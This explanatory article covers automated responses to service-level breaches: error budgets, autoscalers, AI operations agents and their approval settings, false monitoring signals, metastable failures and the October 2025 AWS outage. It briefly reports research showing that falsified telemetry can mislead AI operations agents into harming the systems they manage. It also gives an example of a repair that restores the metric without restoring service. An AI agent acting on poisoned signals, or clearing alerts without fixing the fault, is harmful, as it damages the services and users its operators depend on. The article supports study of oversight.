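# Human oversight of automated systems that respond to service-level breaches

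## How software responds to a service-level breach by itself

Organisations that run a service, such as a payment system or a telephone helpline, commonly set a numerical target for how well it must work. A service-level breach is a failure to meet that target, whether already measured or forecast from current trends. For a long time the normal response was to alert an engineer. Software now does a growing share of the work without waiting for anyone, by adding servers, restarting programs, redirecting traffic, moving staff between tasks or reordering pending jobs. Human oversight is whatever people do to keep control of that software, such as approving an action beforehand, watching while it runs, or checking the record later.

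Suppose an online shop measures the share of payment attempts that succeed without an error. This share is a service-level indicator (SLI), a measure of service quality. The shop wants at least 99.9% of payments to succeed over 30 days, and this target is its service-level objective (SLO). The shop also hosts independent sellers and has a contract with them in which it promises a 99.5% success rate and agrees to refund part of their fee if the checkout does worse. This contract is a service-level agreement (SLA). Companies tend to make the objective stricter than the agreement so that engineers have time to react before the company owes anyone money.

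An objective of 99.9% leaves 0.1% for failure, which engineers call the error budget. Over thirty days, or 43,200 minutes, the budget equals 43.2 minutes of full outage if traffic is even. But traffic is rarely even, and the indicator counts payments, not minutes. A ten-minute outage during a sale with five times the usual traffic therefore uses about as much of the budget as a fifty-minute outage at usual traffic, which is enough to exhaust it for the month.

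To judge how fast trouble is eating into the budget, engineers use the burn rate:

burn rate = observed error rate ÷ allowed error rate

share of budget used = burn rate × time elapsed ÷ length of the period

If 1.44% of payments fail, the burn rate is 1.44 ÷ 0.1 = 14.4. (A full outage has a burn rate of 1,000.) Thirty days have 720 hours, so one hour at 14.4 uses 14.4 ÷ 720, or 2%, of the budget, and 50 hours use all of it. When an alarm goes off after an hour at 14.4, 98% of the budget may therefore be left, and the shop has not yet missed its objective or broken its contract. The software acts on a forecast that assumes the errors are real and will continue.

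### The control loop

The IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess gave the classic description of self-managing software in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003). They thought computer systems were becoming too complex for administrators to tune by hand, and proposed systems that would manage themselves once people had set the goals. The name refers to the autonomic nervous system, which adjusts the heartbeat without conscious attention. In their design, a manager program manages a piece of software or hardware by repeatedly monitoring it, analysing the data, planning changes and executing them, using a shared store of knowledge at every step.

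Suppose the shop releases a new version of the checkout at noon and the new code mishandles one brand of card. In the monitoring step, the system gathers telemetry: counts of failed payments, the program's log lines, traces that follow a single payment from one component to the next, and the results of regular health checks. In the analysis step, it finds that the error rate has been 1.44% for an hour and that nearly all the failures come from the new version. In the planning step, it chooses a remediation, an action that restores the level of service. Extra servers would not fix a fault in the code, so the sensible choice is a rollback to the previous version. In the execution step, the system instructs the deployment tool to put the old version back, and monitoring starts again. The shared knowledge includes the 99.9% objective, a map of which components depend on which, and a history of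 earlier incidents.

Google's site reliability engineers, the staff who keep its services running, built a system called AI Insights. According to Google Cloud's *AI in SRE*, it continuously reviews known incidents and passes what it extracts to the AI agents that investigate new ones.

*Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into eight stages: detect, triage, diagnose, plan, approve, remediate, verify and learn. Most of these are finer divisions of the steps in the 2003 loop. Triage (sorting and ranking the alarms) and diagnosis (finding the cause) together make up analysis, and learning adds entries to the shared knowledge. Approval and verification are new. In the 2003 loop, people set the goal and the software then pursues it with no approval stage. A failed repair shows up there only as another bad reading on the next pass,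 whereas the newer loop explicitly checks that the service has recovered.

A policy determines whether a human must confirm an action, so some actions pass through the "approve" stage with nobody involved. Eshun and colleagues offer their architecture as a prescription drawn from existing products and research, not as the result of an experiment. It shows where a person could step in, but not whether doing so prevents mistakes.

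### Rules, optimisers and AI agents

The decision engine is the part of the system that selects the response to a breach. The kind of engine a company uses strongly affects oversight because it determines how well anyone can predict what the system will do.

The simplest kind is a fixed rule, and the most familiar fixed rule is the autoscaler, which adds or removes computing capacity as load changes. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software across many machines, has one called the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler. Its core is a single line of arithmetic:

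copies needed = copies running × measured load ÷ target load, rounded up

If four copies of the checkout run at 90% of their processor capacity and the target is 60%, the rule gives 4 × 90 ÷ 60 = 6, so two more copies start. An engineer can calculate this response in advance. But the rule doesn't identify the cause of a problem. It would probably do nothing about the faulty card code, since failed payments don't necessarily keep the processors busy. If the shop had set it to scale on errors instead, it would have started more copies of the broken version.

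An optimiser compares many possible actions and picks the one that scores best against a stated goal. Suppose a checkout must handle 1,200 payments a second, a large server handles 500 for $1.00 an hour, and a small one handles 200 for $0.45. Three large servers cost $3.00 an hour and six small ones cost $2.70. Two large and one small cost $2.45 and carry exactly the required load, so the optimiser chooses those. People made the important judgements earlier, when they decided to minimise cost and supplied the capacity figures. The cheapest option has no spare capacity, so it would fall short if the true requirement turned out to be 1,250 payments a second.

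AI agents are the newest kind of automated response. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, describe them as large language models with added reasoning loops, memory and access to outside tools, which let them plan and carry out a task. They considered cloud operations a good fit because the tasks are structured and repetitive, the results are fairly easy to check, and the cloud already offers interfaces that a program can call. An agent queries the telemetry, reads logs, looks up past incidents and then proposes or performs a repair, without anyone having to specify beforehand which action should follow which symptom. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, a guide to the company's Azure SRE Agent, presents this flexibility as the main advantage over ordinary scripts, since the same symptom may lead to a restart on one occasion and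 to extra capacity on another.

Microsoft illustrates the process with an invented incident. At 3:47 a.m., an alarm reports high memory use on a production service. The agent finds that memory use has climbed for two hours to 94%, that there was no recent release, and that a restart fixed a similar problem before. It recommends a restart, after which memory use falls to 42%. The repair is quick and plausible, but an engineer might question it, because steadily climbing memory use often points to a leak in the code. In that case, the restart only postpones the next alarm.

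Fixed rules and AI agents can work together. Eshun and colleagues propose sending known failures to fixed rules and keeping AI agents for incidents whose diagnosis depends on context. In one example that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives for its own agent, all requests queue at a single copy of a program, and the agent recommends installing the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler. The agent diagnoses the problem once, and the autoscaler, if installed, then follows a fixed rule. Google's *AI in SRE* describes how the company's internal operations separate the reasoning engine, AI Operator, from Actus, the system that carries out the actions. This kind of separation gives engineers a place to enforce limits whatever the reasoning engine proposes.

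Any of these engines can reallocate computing capacity, staff or workflows, meaning the pending tasks themselves. The shop's system might move two machines from an overnight reporting job to the checkout. Call-centre software might move staff from e-mail to the phones when callers are waiting too long. AWS explains that when its agent finds several tickets about the same fault, it links the duplicates to the main investigation, and the linked tasks do not start automatically. This keeps a team from investigating the same fault repeatedly, but a ticket wrongly marked as a duplicate waits until somebody notices.

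### In, on and out of the loop

Writing on automation uses three phrases for the human's role. A person in the loop approves each action before it happens. For example, the system prepares a rollback and waits for the on-call engineer to accept it. A person on the loop watches and can intervene, but the system acts without waiting for approval. When people are out of the loop, nobody follows the action as it happens, though someone may read about it later. One system can use all three arrangements for different actions, and vendors offer them as settings with names such as autonomy levels or run modes.

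In practice, being "on" the loop differs little from being "out" of it. Microsoft's *Run Modes* shows a restart prompt with a warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. An engineer who learns of such a restart only after it has finished has no chance to stop it. A person is usefully on the loop only if they are watching and the action is slow enough to interrupt or easy enough to reverse.

Firms automate repairs mainly to avoid the delay of waiting for a person. Microsoft describes a typical manual repair as five minutes of investigation followed by ten minutes of finding the right screen, confirming and checking. For the checkout, fifteen minutes of full outage uses about 35% of the month's error budget, but fifteen minutes at a burn rate of 14.4 uses only 0.5%. Delay is therefore a strong reason to automate the response to sudden, total failures, but a rather weak one for slower failures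 like the second, where an engineer could take an hour to decide and use only 2% of the budget.

The other reason is volume. Microsoft says more than 1,300 of its agents work on its own services, with over 35,000 incidents mitigated and more than 20,000 engineering hours saved each month. These are the seller's figures, but their scale helps explain why a company would not want a person to read every alarm.

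Some of the time can be saved without removing people from the response. When AWS made its agent generally available in March 2026, it reported that Western Governors University, an online university in the United States, had used the agent to resolve a service disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours. The agent could not make changes itself until an update on 25 August 2026, according to *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026). The time saved therefore seems to have come from faster diagnosis, with people still making the repair.

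Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, wants customers to supervise their AI agents less. According to Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*, he said at the company's re:Invent conference in 2026 that many companies still have people supervise their agents and approve each action individually, and that this limits the technology's usefulness. AWS would benefit from such a change, since it announced a product, Greenlight, that is meant to hold agents to fixed rules so that customers can trust them with less supervision.

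### What the main cloud products did by December 2026

All the large cloud providers have sold autoscalers for years. These act without waiting for approval, following a rule that a person approved when setting it up. Makers of the newer AI agents generally give them less freedom, though the amount varies considerably from agent to agent.

AWS introduced AWS Ops Agent, the successor to AWS DevOps Agent, as generally available at re:Invent, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026). AWS says the agent starts investigating as soon as an alert arrives and sends its findings to the team's chat and ticketing tools, all without approval. By default, the agent can take read-only actions but cannot create or modify resources, according to the August entry in AWS's *What's new*. If a customer turns on those actions, the agent proposes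 the exact operation, its target and the steps to reverse it, and AWS says "nothing runs until you approve". Takayama tested this on two staged faults in August. The agent restored a missing network route after a click on "Approve", but it could not restore a deleted firewall rule, apparently because AWS had left that operation off its list of supported actions. AWS also blocks deletions by the agent, even when the operator has approved them.

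Microsoft allows Azure SRE Agent considerably more. A new agent can only read until the customer grants it permission to write, and Microsoft blocks delete commands and any access to stored secrets. Within those limits, the agent can run any command an administrator could type, such as restarting a service, resizing a virtual machine or assigning access rights. The agent's general default is to ask before acting, but Microsoft states that each incident response plan, which governs how the agent responds to an alarm, is initially set to let it act alone. On the same page, Microsoft recommends human review for production incidents. If a customer grants write access and doesn't change the plan's setting, the agent will act on those incidents without the recommended review.

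Google lets its automated tools do less on customers' systems than on its own. In April 2026 it began a private preview in which Gemini Cloud Assist investigates alerts in the background without making changes, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist release notes*. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that Google's Observability Agent for databases can carry out repairs once engineers approve them. For its own services, Google describes AI Operator and Actus as tools for autonomous mitigation.

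Products from outside the three big clouds vary even more in how much they automate. Eshun and colleagues compared eight commercial products in mid-2026, using the vendors' public documentation rather than tests. IBM Databand detects failures in data pipelines but does not repair them. Databricks Genie ZeroOps, then in preview, tries out a fix on a copy of the data and applies it once a user approves. ServiceNow came closest to automating the whole process, with agents that investigate problems and carry out repairs through its own workflow system. The products that automated the most came from vendors that also owned the surrounding platform, because this let the agent see the dependencies and act on them. The shop's checkout is harder for all of these products to handle if it runs across several suppliers' systems.

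## How the monitoring signal can be wrong

Every later step of the control loop depends on the telemetry, which can be wrong in either direction. A false trigger shows a breach where there is none, so the system repairs something that works. In a missed breach, the indicator still meets its objective while the service is failing, for example when customers cannot pay, so the system does not respond. Errors can enter when a monitor takes a reading, when the reading travels to the decision engine, when software combines many readings into one number, and when people choose what that number should represent.

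### Where errors enter

Monitors commonly test a server with a health check, a small request that the server must answer within a few seconds. A working server can fail this test. Cloudsoft's *Consequences of bad health checks in AWS Application Load Balancer* describes an application whose threads, the parts of a program that each handle one request, were all busy with customers' requests that were waiting for a database. The health checks joined the same queue and timed out, so the load balancer, which spreads requests across servers, took working servers out of service. Cloudsoft recommends giving health checks their own threads. This stops the false triggers, but a server would then pass its checks even while customers' requests were stuck in the queue.

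A probe can also test too much. AWS's *Configure probes and load balancer health checks* warns that if every copy's check depends on the same database, losing the connection to it can make all the copies fail at once. AWS's *Failure management* advises against including optional components, since a fault in the shop's product recommendations, for example, would then make the whole checkout look unhealthy. Other probes test too little. Amazon Route 53, which directs internet traffic to a company's servers, does not validate security certificates in its health checks, according to AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 determines whether a health check is healthy*. If the shop's certificate expired, browsers would warn customers away while the checks kept passing. Researchers call the wider problem of components degrading while failure detectors report health "gray failure". *When Errors Become Narratives*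 (2026) credits the term to Huang and colleagues, who described such failures as the cause of most cloud incidents.

A reading can also become ambiguous before it reaches the decision engine. A zero may mean that a service is idle or that the measurement failed. In December 2020 Google's automation acted on a false zero, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week's outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020), which draws on the company's incident report. Google was moving its User ID Service, which handles logins, to a new system for allocating storage, and parts of the old system left in place reported the service's usage as 0. The automation cut the service's storage allowance, so the account database could no longer save changes and people could not log in to Gmail or YouTube for about an hour. Google had safety checks against unintended cuts, but they did not cover a single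 service with a reported load of zero. Engineers had made the change in October and a grace period delayed the cut, so people had weeks to notice the implausible zero.

Outdated data can cause similar damage. *A Terrible, Horrible, No-Good, Very Bad Day at Slack* describes an outage at the workplace messaging company in May 2020. Each load balancer kept a list of available web servers, and a bug stopped the lists from updating. The autoscaler kept adding and removing servers all day, but most load balancers could send requests only to servers that had been running since the morning. When traffic fell at the end of the business day, the autoscaler removed the oldest servers first, and too few of the listed servers remained. Slack had an alarm for this situation, but it was broken and nobody had noticed, partly because the system had run for so long without needing changes.

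When the errors began that afternoon, an engineer added more servers, but this didn't help because only some servers were overloaded. An average over all of them would have hidden the overloaded group. Similarly, Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* warns that the autoscaler adds up the load of all the programs inside a copy, so one program can be very busy while the total looks acceptable. The shop's indicator has the same weakness. If one payment in 2,000 uses a rare brand of card and all of those payments fail, the overall error rate is 0.05%, half of what the 99.9% objective allows, so the shop can meet its objective every month even though nobody with that card can buy anything.

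Engineers often measure something convenient in place of what users experience. Slack used processor load as one sign of how many servers it needed, but on 4 January 2021 the readings, though accurate, stopped indicating demand. *Slack's Outage on January 4th 2021* explains that an overloaded part of AWS's network was dropping data, so Slack's servers spent longer waiting for replies. Because waiting takes little processing, processor load fell, and the autoscaler removed servers just as users were running into trouble. Slack also tracked how many threads were in use, and this signal soon led the autoscaler to reverse its decision and try to add 1,200 servers in 14 minutes.

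Software can also mistake a normal change for a fault. In *AlertGuardian*, Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at a large internet company. Scheduled restarts set off a surge of alerts every night, and some thresholds were so low that ordinary fluctuations crossed them. Google says it is hard to find one fixed threshold for a product that customers use in many different ways, and it is adding models that learn a service's regular behaviour and flag departures from it. But it acknowledges that such methods can easily misread a new feature launch or an ordinary shift in traffic as a failure.

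Some false telemetry is deliberate. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed that outsiders can falsify telemetry to mislead AI operations agents into harming the systems they manage.

### Why most triggers can be false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if real breaches are rare enough. Suppose a company checks 1,000 services once a minute, and a check gives a false alarm 0.01% of the time. On a typical day there are 20 real breaches, and the system catches 19 of them. It also raises about 144 false alarms.

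checks per day = 1,000 × 1,440 = 1,440,000

false triggers per day = 1,440,000 × 0.0001 = 144

share of triggers that are real = 19 ÷ (19 + 144) ≈ 12%

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* defines precision as the share of alarms that correspond to real events, and recall as the share of real events that trigger an alarm. Here recall is 95% but precision is only 12%, because there are so many healthy checks that the tiny fraction that trigger false alarms outnumbers the breaches. If the company cut the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level, it would still have about 14 false triggers a day and a precision of 57%.

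Yu and colleagues found that more than 70% of the systems they studied averaged at least 200 alerts a minute (288,000 a day), and that some raised tens of thousands of alerts a day without any failure. If people receive these alerts, they lose time and may overlook the real ones. If software attempts a repair after every alert, each false one can cause an unnecessary restart or shift of capacity.

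As a remedy, the researchers used a filter that removed about 94% to 95% of alerts. It adds an artificial alert to every minute of data and learns which real alerts constantly appear with it, since an alert that is always on carries little information. A real fault left unfixed for days would presumably produce much the same pattern. The researchers also used AI agents to propose better alert rules, and the company's engineers accepted 375 of 1,174 proposals (32%).

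A simpler remedy is to require agreement between several time windows. Google recommends alerting an engineer if the burn rate exceeds 14.4 over both the past hour and the past five minutes. The one-hour window filters out brief spikes, and the five-minute window lets the alarm stop soon after the errors do. Suppose a faulty monitor at the checkout reports 10% failures for one minute. If traffic is even, the five-minute average is 2% but the hourly average is 0.17%, well below the 1.44% threshold, so there is no alarm. If the monitor instead reports 100% failures for that minute, the hourly average reaches 1.67% and the alarm goes off. The windows therefore filter out small, short monitoring errors but offer little protection against large or lasting ones, because both use the same readings.

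Stricter rules can also miss real breaches. Google advises against simply requiring errors to continue without a break for some minimum time. If the minimum is ten minutes, a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten never sets off the alarm, even though each failure uses almost 12% of the month's error budget.

Low-traffic services need separate treatment because a single failure sharply raises their error rate. If a service receives ten requests an hour and one fails, the hourly error rate is 10%. For an objective of 99.9%, this is a burn rate of 100, and the one failed request has used 13.9% of the month's error budget. Google suggests grouping related small services so that the alarm is based on more requests, but one of them can then fail completely without appearing significant in the group's error rate.

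A second signal improves precision much more if its errors have different causes from the first signal's. In the example below, the second signal confirms 95% of the real breaches that the first signal catches. It also confirms 5% of the false alarms, except in the last row, where half of the false alarms come from a cause that affects both signals.

| Arrangement | False triggers per day | Real breaches caught | Share of triggers that are real |
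|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 144 | 19 | 12% |
| Two signals with unrelated errors | 7 | 18 | 71% |
| Two signals, half of the false alarms from a shared cause | 76 | 18 | 19% |

In the last row, the second signal confirms all 72 false alarms from the shared cause, and a third signal with the same weakness wouldn't remove them.

During Slack's outage in January 2021, several monitoring signals failed from a shared cause. The company's dashboards and alarms reached their databases through the same overloaded AWS network as Slack itself, so they failed too. Health checks on the web servers failed for the same reason. The first warning had come from an outside monitoring service. A fault at a large cloud provider can affect many signals at once. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the AWS outage of October 2025 spread through 141 AWS services.

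Route 53 reduces one shared cause of error by checking each server from locations around the world. It considers a server healthy if more than 18% of the checkers can reach it, so a local network problem does not count as a server failure. But all the checkers send the same test to the same server, so a badly configured test would make them all wrong. AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 averts failover problems* describes a partial safeguard. If every server a company has listed looks unhealthy, Route 53 treats them all as healthy and keeps sending traffic. This is sensible because an application may be serving users while failing its checks, and if every server really is down, there is nowhere better to send the traffic.

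### What to do when data is missing

A monitoring system needs a rule for handling readings that don't arrive. CloudWatch, the AWS monitoring service, lets customers choose the rule. AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* describes four options. If five readings in a row are missing, an alarm that counts missing readings as good shows all clear, and one that counts them as bad goes off. An alarm set to keep its current state does not change, and one that treats the readings simply as missing enters a separate state called "insufficient data".

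AWS suggests counting gaps in monitoring data as bad if the source should report continuously, and as good if it produces data only when errors occur. For alarms that can stop or restart a server, AWS recommends treating gaps as missing and acting only in the alarm state, because reporting can fail while the server is fine. Even with this setting, an alarm that normally needs three bad readings can go off after one bad reading followed by two missing ones.

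The Horizontal Pod Autoscaler has a more cautious rule. It first uses the copies that report to work out whether to add or remove capacity. It then recalculates with an assumption about the silent copies that makes the change smaller. When removing capacity, it assumes that silent copies are running at 100% of the target load, and when adding capacity, it assumes that they carry no load. Take ten copies with a target of 60%, of which eight report and two are silent:

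removing, if eight report 30%: (8 × 30 + 2 × 60) ÷ 10 = 36%, so 10 × 36 ÷ 60 = 6 copies

adding, if eight report 90%: (8 × 90 + 2 × 0) ÷ 10 = 72%, so 10 × 72 ÷ 60 = 12 copies

If the autoscaler had applied the reported average to all ten copies, it would have cut the number to five or raised it to fifteen. It makes no change if recalculating the average to include the missing copies reverses the direction of scaling. For example, if only six of the ten copies reported, at 75%, the autoscaler would add capacity based on those reports alone. Counting the four missing copies as 0% brings the average down to 45%, which is low enough to remove capacity, so the autoscaler would keep all ten copies.

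The rule limits the size of a mistaken change, but it doesn't always protect users. The two copies may be silent because they are overwhelmed, and twelve copies could then be too few. The rule also works only if the system detects that data is missing. If the two silent copies in the first calculation had falsely reported zero, the average would have been 24% and the autoscaler would have cut the service to four copies.

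Kubernetes favours keeping capacity more clearly when the autoscaler uses several measurements and cannot obtain one of them. It can still add copies based on the others, but it will not remove any. The autoscaler's decisions are also harder for an engineer to check because Kubernetes displays the average before it is adjusted for missing data. In the first calculation, the engineer would see 30%, which implies five copies, but would find six running.

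### Checking the number against the service

Google reports that statistical anomalies in its metrics do not always correspond to harm to users. It therefore built Detectr, which looks for signs of outages in what users write on social media, in product forums and to customer support. Detectr uses Google's Gemini models to discard irrelevant posts, group related reports, remove groups that look like noise and write a structured report for the responsible team. Teams in Cloud, Ads, YouTube and Search use it. Google says that engineers learned of many outages mainly through Detectr, and that earlier detection and better understanding have reduced the impact on customers by hundreds of hours in total.

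User reports are a useful second signal because they don't pass through the company's own probes and dashboards. Google also argues that the effort of writing a complaint filters out noise. But that effort also makes complaints slow and incomplete, since users must notice a problem and then bother to report it. Detectr suits services with millions of users, but a small shop might receive two complaints about a rare card brand and lose the other customers without hearing from them.

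A second source is also useful after a repair, because an action can restore the number without restoring the service, particularly when the indicator becomes the target. Google's AI Operator waits for a set period after a repair and ends its work if the alert has cleared. In the earlier example of a new checkout version that mishandles one brand of card, the system could clear the alert by removing that brand from the payment page. The failed attempts would stop and the success rate would return to 99.9%, but the affected customers still could not pay with their cards.

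The same thing can happen without anyone choosing a misleading repair. Some CloudWatch alarms monitor many servers through a single query, and if one server stops reporting, that server's status changes to "OK" regardless of the setting for missing data. Shutting down a failing server would therefore clear its alarm, whether or not service to its users had recovered. Artificial test requests, which Google suggests for services with little traffic, can also hide a failure. If the shop's test payments succeed while real ones fail, the test payments raise the overall success rate.

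To judge whether a repair worked, the shop needs a measure that the repair can improve only by fixing the problem. It could compare the number of completed orders with the usual number for that hour. But if only 1.44% of payments were failing, the loss would probably be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation, so the shop would have to count completed orders separately for each brand of card.

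## How automatic repair turns a wrong signal into an outage

When a load balancer takes a working server out of service because of a false trigger, the customers do not go away. Their requests go to the remaining servers, which now have more to do. Suppose a group of servers runs at utilisation u, the share of its capacity in use, and the system wrongly removes a fraction f of the servers:

load on each remaining server = u ÷ (1 − f)

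If the online shop runs its checkout on ten servers at 60% load, three false removals push the other seven to 86%. A fourth pushes the rest to 100%, and a fifth would leave the load 20% above capacity. Servers tend to slow down well before they reach 100%, because requests arrive unevenly and have to queue. If the shop's health checks start timing out at 85% load, three false removals are enough to make the other servers fail their checks, and the load balancer then removes those too.

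By this time the signal is correct. An engineer who opens the dashboard sees overloaded servers failing their checks, and would have to go back through the history to find that the first three servers were healthy.

A group of servers running at load u can absorb any false removal smaller than 1 − u, which is 40% of the servers at 60% load but only 20% at 80% load. Companies still run close to the limit because idle servers cost money. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the company can serve 3,000 a second with the same database. If the cache then fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

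### Repairs that swing back and forth

An autoscaler can overshoot if its readings lag behind its actions. Suppose ten copies of the checkout run at 90% load with a target of 60%, so that fifteen copies would be right. Suppose also that each reading is one check old. The Horizontal Pod Autoscaler's formula then gives this sequence:

| Check | Copies running | Reading, one check old | Copies ordered |
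|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 90% | 23 |
| 3 | 23 | 60% | 23 |
| 4 | 23 | 39% | 15 |
| 5 | 15 | 39% | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 60% | 10 |
| 7 | 10 | 90% | 15 |

Demand stays constant and requires 15 copies, but the service keeps cycling between ten and 23. Kubernetes runs its autoscaler every 15 seconds by default, so a full cycle would take 90 seconds. Kubernetes' *KEP-4951*, a proposal for changing the autoscaler, explains that the software skips small adjustments to avoid this kind of cycling. For example, it doesn't raise a service from 100 copies to 107 when the load is 1.07 times the target. Skipping small adjustments wouldn't stop the cycling between ten and 23 copies, because the readings are as much as 50% above the target or 35% below it. The autoscaler would have to wait until the readings reflected its last change before making another.

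*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, drawn from the platform's internal incident report. A program called a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent it a regular "heartbeat" message. If the heartbeats stopped, the manager put that server to sleep and woke an idle one. When some servers crashed, the others became so busy that they missed heartbeats while still serving players. The manager put them to sleep, which was almost immediate, but waking their replacements took much longer. The replacements therefore joined a group that was already too small, became overloaded and missed their own heartbeats. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed servers had recovered.

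The researchers designed a manager that delays the sleep command until the replacement is running. The delay must be longer than the wake-up time plus the heartbeat timeout, so if waking takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10, the manager must wait more than 70. They proved that this design recovers from any temporary wave of crashes, even if its designer doesn't know that busy servers miss heartbeats. The proof assumes a simplified model in which overload disappears as soon as enough servers are active.

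Two automated tools can also undo each other's work. Suppose the shop's repair system rolls the checkout back from the version that fails on one brand of card. A second tool, which keeps every server on the newest approved release, then reinstalls that version. Both tools would record each of these actions as successful. If each acts ten minutes after the other, the faulty version runs half the time, so the average error rate is 0.72% instead of 1.44%, and the 30-day error budget lasts 100 hours instead of 50.

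Ford (2012), in *Icebergs in the Clouds*, imagined a subtler conflict between two companies' automatic controllers. An application provider rents two virtual servers, and once a minute its load balancer shifts traffic to the one that responded faster. The company that owns the hardware runs a power controller that, also once a minute, speeds up busy processors and slows down idle ones to save power. If server 1 is slightly busier, the load balancer moves some of its traffic to server 2 just as the power controller speeds server 1 up. Server 1 now has too little to do, so in the next minute it gets more traffic and a slower processor. The swings grow until all the traffic jumps back and forth between the servers, which halves the total capacity.

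Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite a real incident comparable to this example, which Ford called "perhaps contrived". After an air-conditioning failure, a thermal manager put an overheated server to sleep. A load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and assigned it more work, so the server kept overheating. The fault in Ford's example would be harder for a person to see, because neither company knows how the other's control loop works and both have commercial reasons to keep their own secret.

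### Overload that outlasts its cause

In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) described a pattern they had observed over years of running large systems. In a metastable failure, a temporary problem overloads a system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the problem has gone. They considered such failures much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

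The most common feedback loop involves retries. A retry is a very simple automatic repair in which a program resends a request that got no answer in time. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second, customers send 80, and each customer's program retries twice. A network fault lasting a few seconds makes all the requests time out, so each arrives three times and the server faces 240 requests a second. When the fault ends, the server is still far behind. It spends much of its time on requests whose senders have already given up and tried again, and the new attempts keep the load high.

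Huang and colleagues worked out how low the normal load must be for a system to recover by itself:

safe load = normal capacity ÷ greatest possible amplification

In this example the safe load is 100 ÷ 3, or about 33 requests a second. To be sure of recovery, the company would have to turn away about 58% of its customers for a while, add a lot of capacity, or change the retry rule. If programs can retry without limit, there is no safe load.

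People have very little time to prevent the loop from starting. Huang and colleagues showed that a system is sure to recover if amplification stays below capacity divided by normal load while the original problem lasts. Here the limit is 100 ÷ 80, or 1.25. If programs wait five seconds before retrying, the first round of retries doubles the load, so recovery is no longer guaranteed after about five seconds. No on-call engineer can diagnose a fault that quickly, so people tend to step in after the loop has started.

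Huang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of public incident reports to see how often this happens. They found 21 metastable failures and added one from Twitter, making 22 at 11 organisations. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures, and the outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours. In over 55% of cases, engineers directly reduced the load, for example by rejecting requests. The reports often lacked detail, so the researchers had to use their judgement and marked several cases as only plausible.

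The Twitter failure began when the company ran a peak-load test on a busy day. A growing queue filled the service's memory, automatic memory clearing slowed the service, and the queue grew further. This feedback loop did not depend on retries. The success rate stayed below its objective until the service restarted.

The survey covers only incidents serious enough for a company to publish a report, so it cannot show how many temporary faults passed without harm. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastability as a rare cause of failure overall but a surprisingly common cause of widely reported cloud outages.

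Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that overload, the usual explanation, is a symptom of components that would each settle down alone but keep disturbing one another. In their simulation, a server could handle 35 requests per step, received 30, and got a retry of each unanswered request every four steps. It recovered from a small surge in demand, but after a larger one its backlog grew without end. They argue that answering new requests before retries can prevent this without turning customers away. That would be much less disruptive than rejecting requests, but engineers would need to build it in beforehand.

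### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, several of these patterns occurred in sequence in AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to software that manages the addresses of DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory. The addresses change constantly, so AWS automated the updates. A component called the DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan of addresses. Three copies of another component, the DNS Enactor, independently apply the plans, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

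Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. That night, one Enactor passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began a clean-up that deletes old ones. Just then, the delayed Enactor, relying on its outdated check, overwrote DynamoDB's entry with its old plan. The clean-up then deleted that plan, and with it every address for DynamoDB in the region. This left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so the automation could not repair the empty record.

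From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB in that region found no address. Engineers identified the cause 50 minutes later and restored the record by 2:25 a.m.

But restoring the record caused trouble elsewhere. AWS tracks the physical servers that host its customers' virtual machines through leases, which its DropletWorkflow Manager must renew every few minutes. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to re-establish them across the region, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and the manager queued more attempts. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it closely fits the metastable pattern because retries kept the system overloaded after the original fault was gone. Virtual machines already running kept working, but customers could not start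 new ones.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other fixes, engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting selected parts of the manager at 4:14 a.m. This cleared the queues, and all the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

The recovery then produced false signals. Network settings were backlogged, so new virtual machines started without a working connection. AWS's health-check system put some of these machines into service too early, and checks on its network load balancers failed even though the load-balancer nodes and the servers behind them were healthy. The results alternated between failure and success, so the automation repeatedly removed working nodes and put them back. The extra work slowed the health-check system, and the late checks triggered automatic failover, which moves traffic away from an entire availability zone (one of the separate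 sites that make up a region).

If an application runs in three equal zones, each at 60% load, losing one raises the load on the other two to 90%. If each starts at 70%, the load rises to 105%. AWS says customers saw more connection errors where the remaining healthy capacity was too small.

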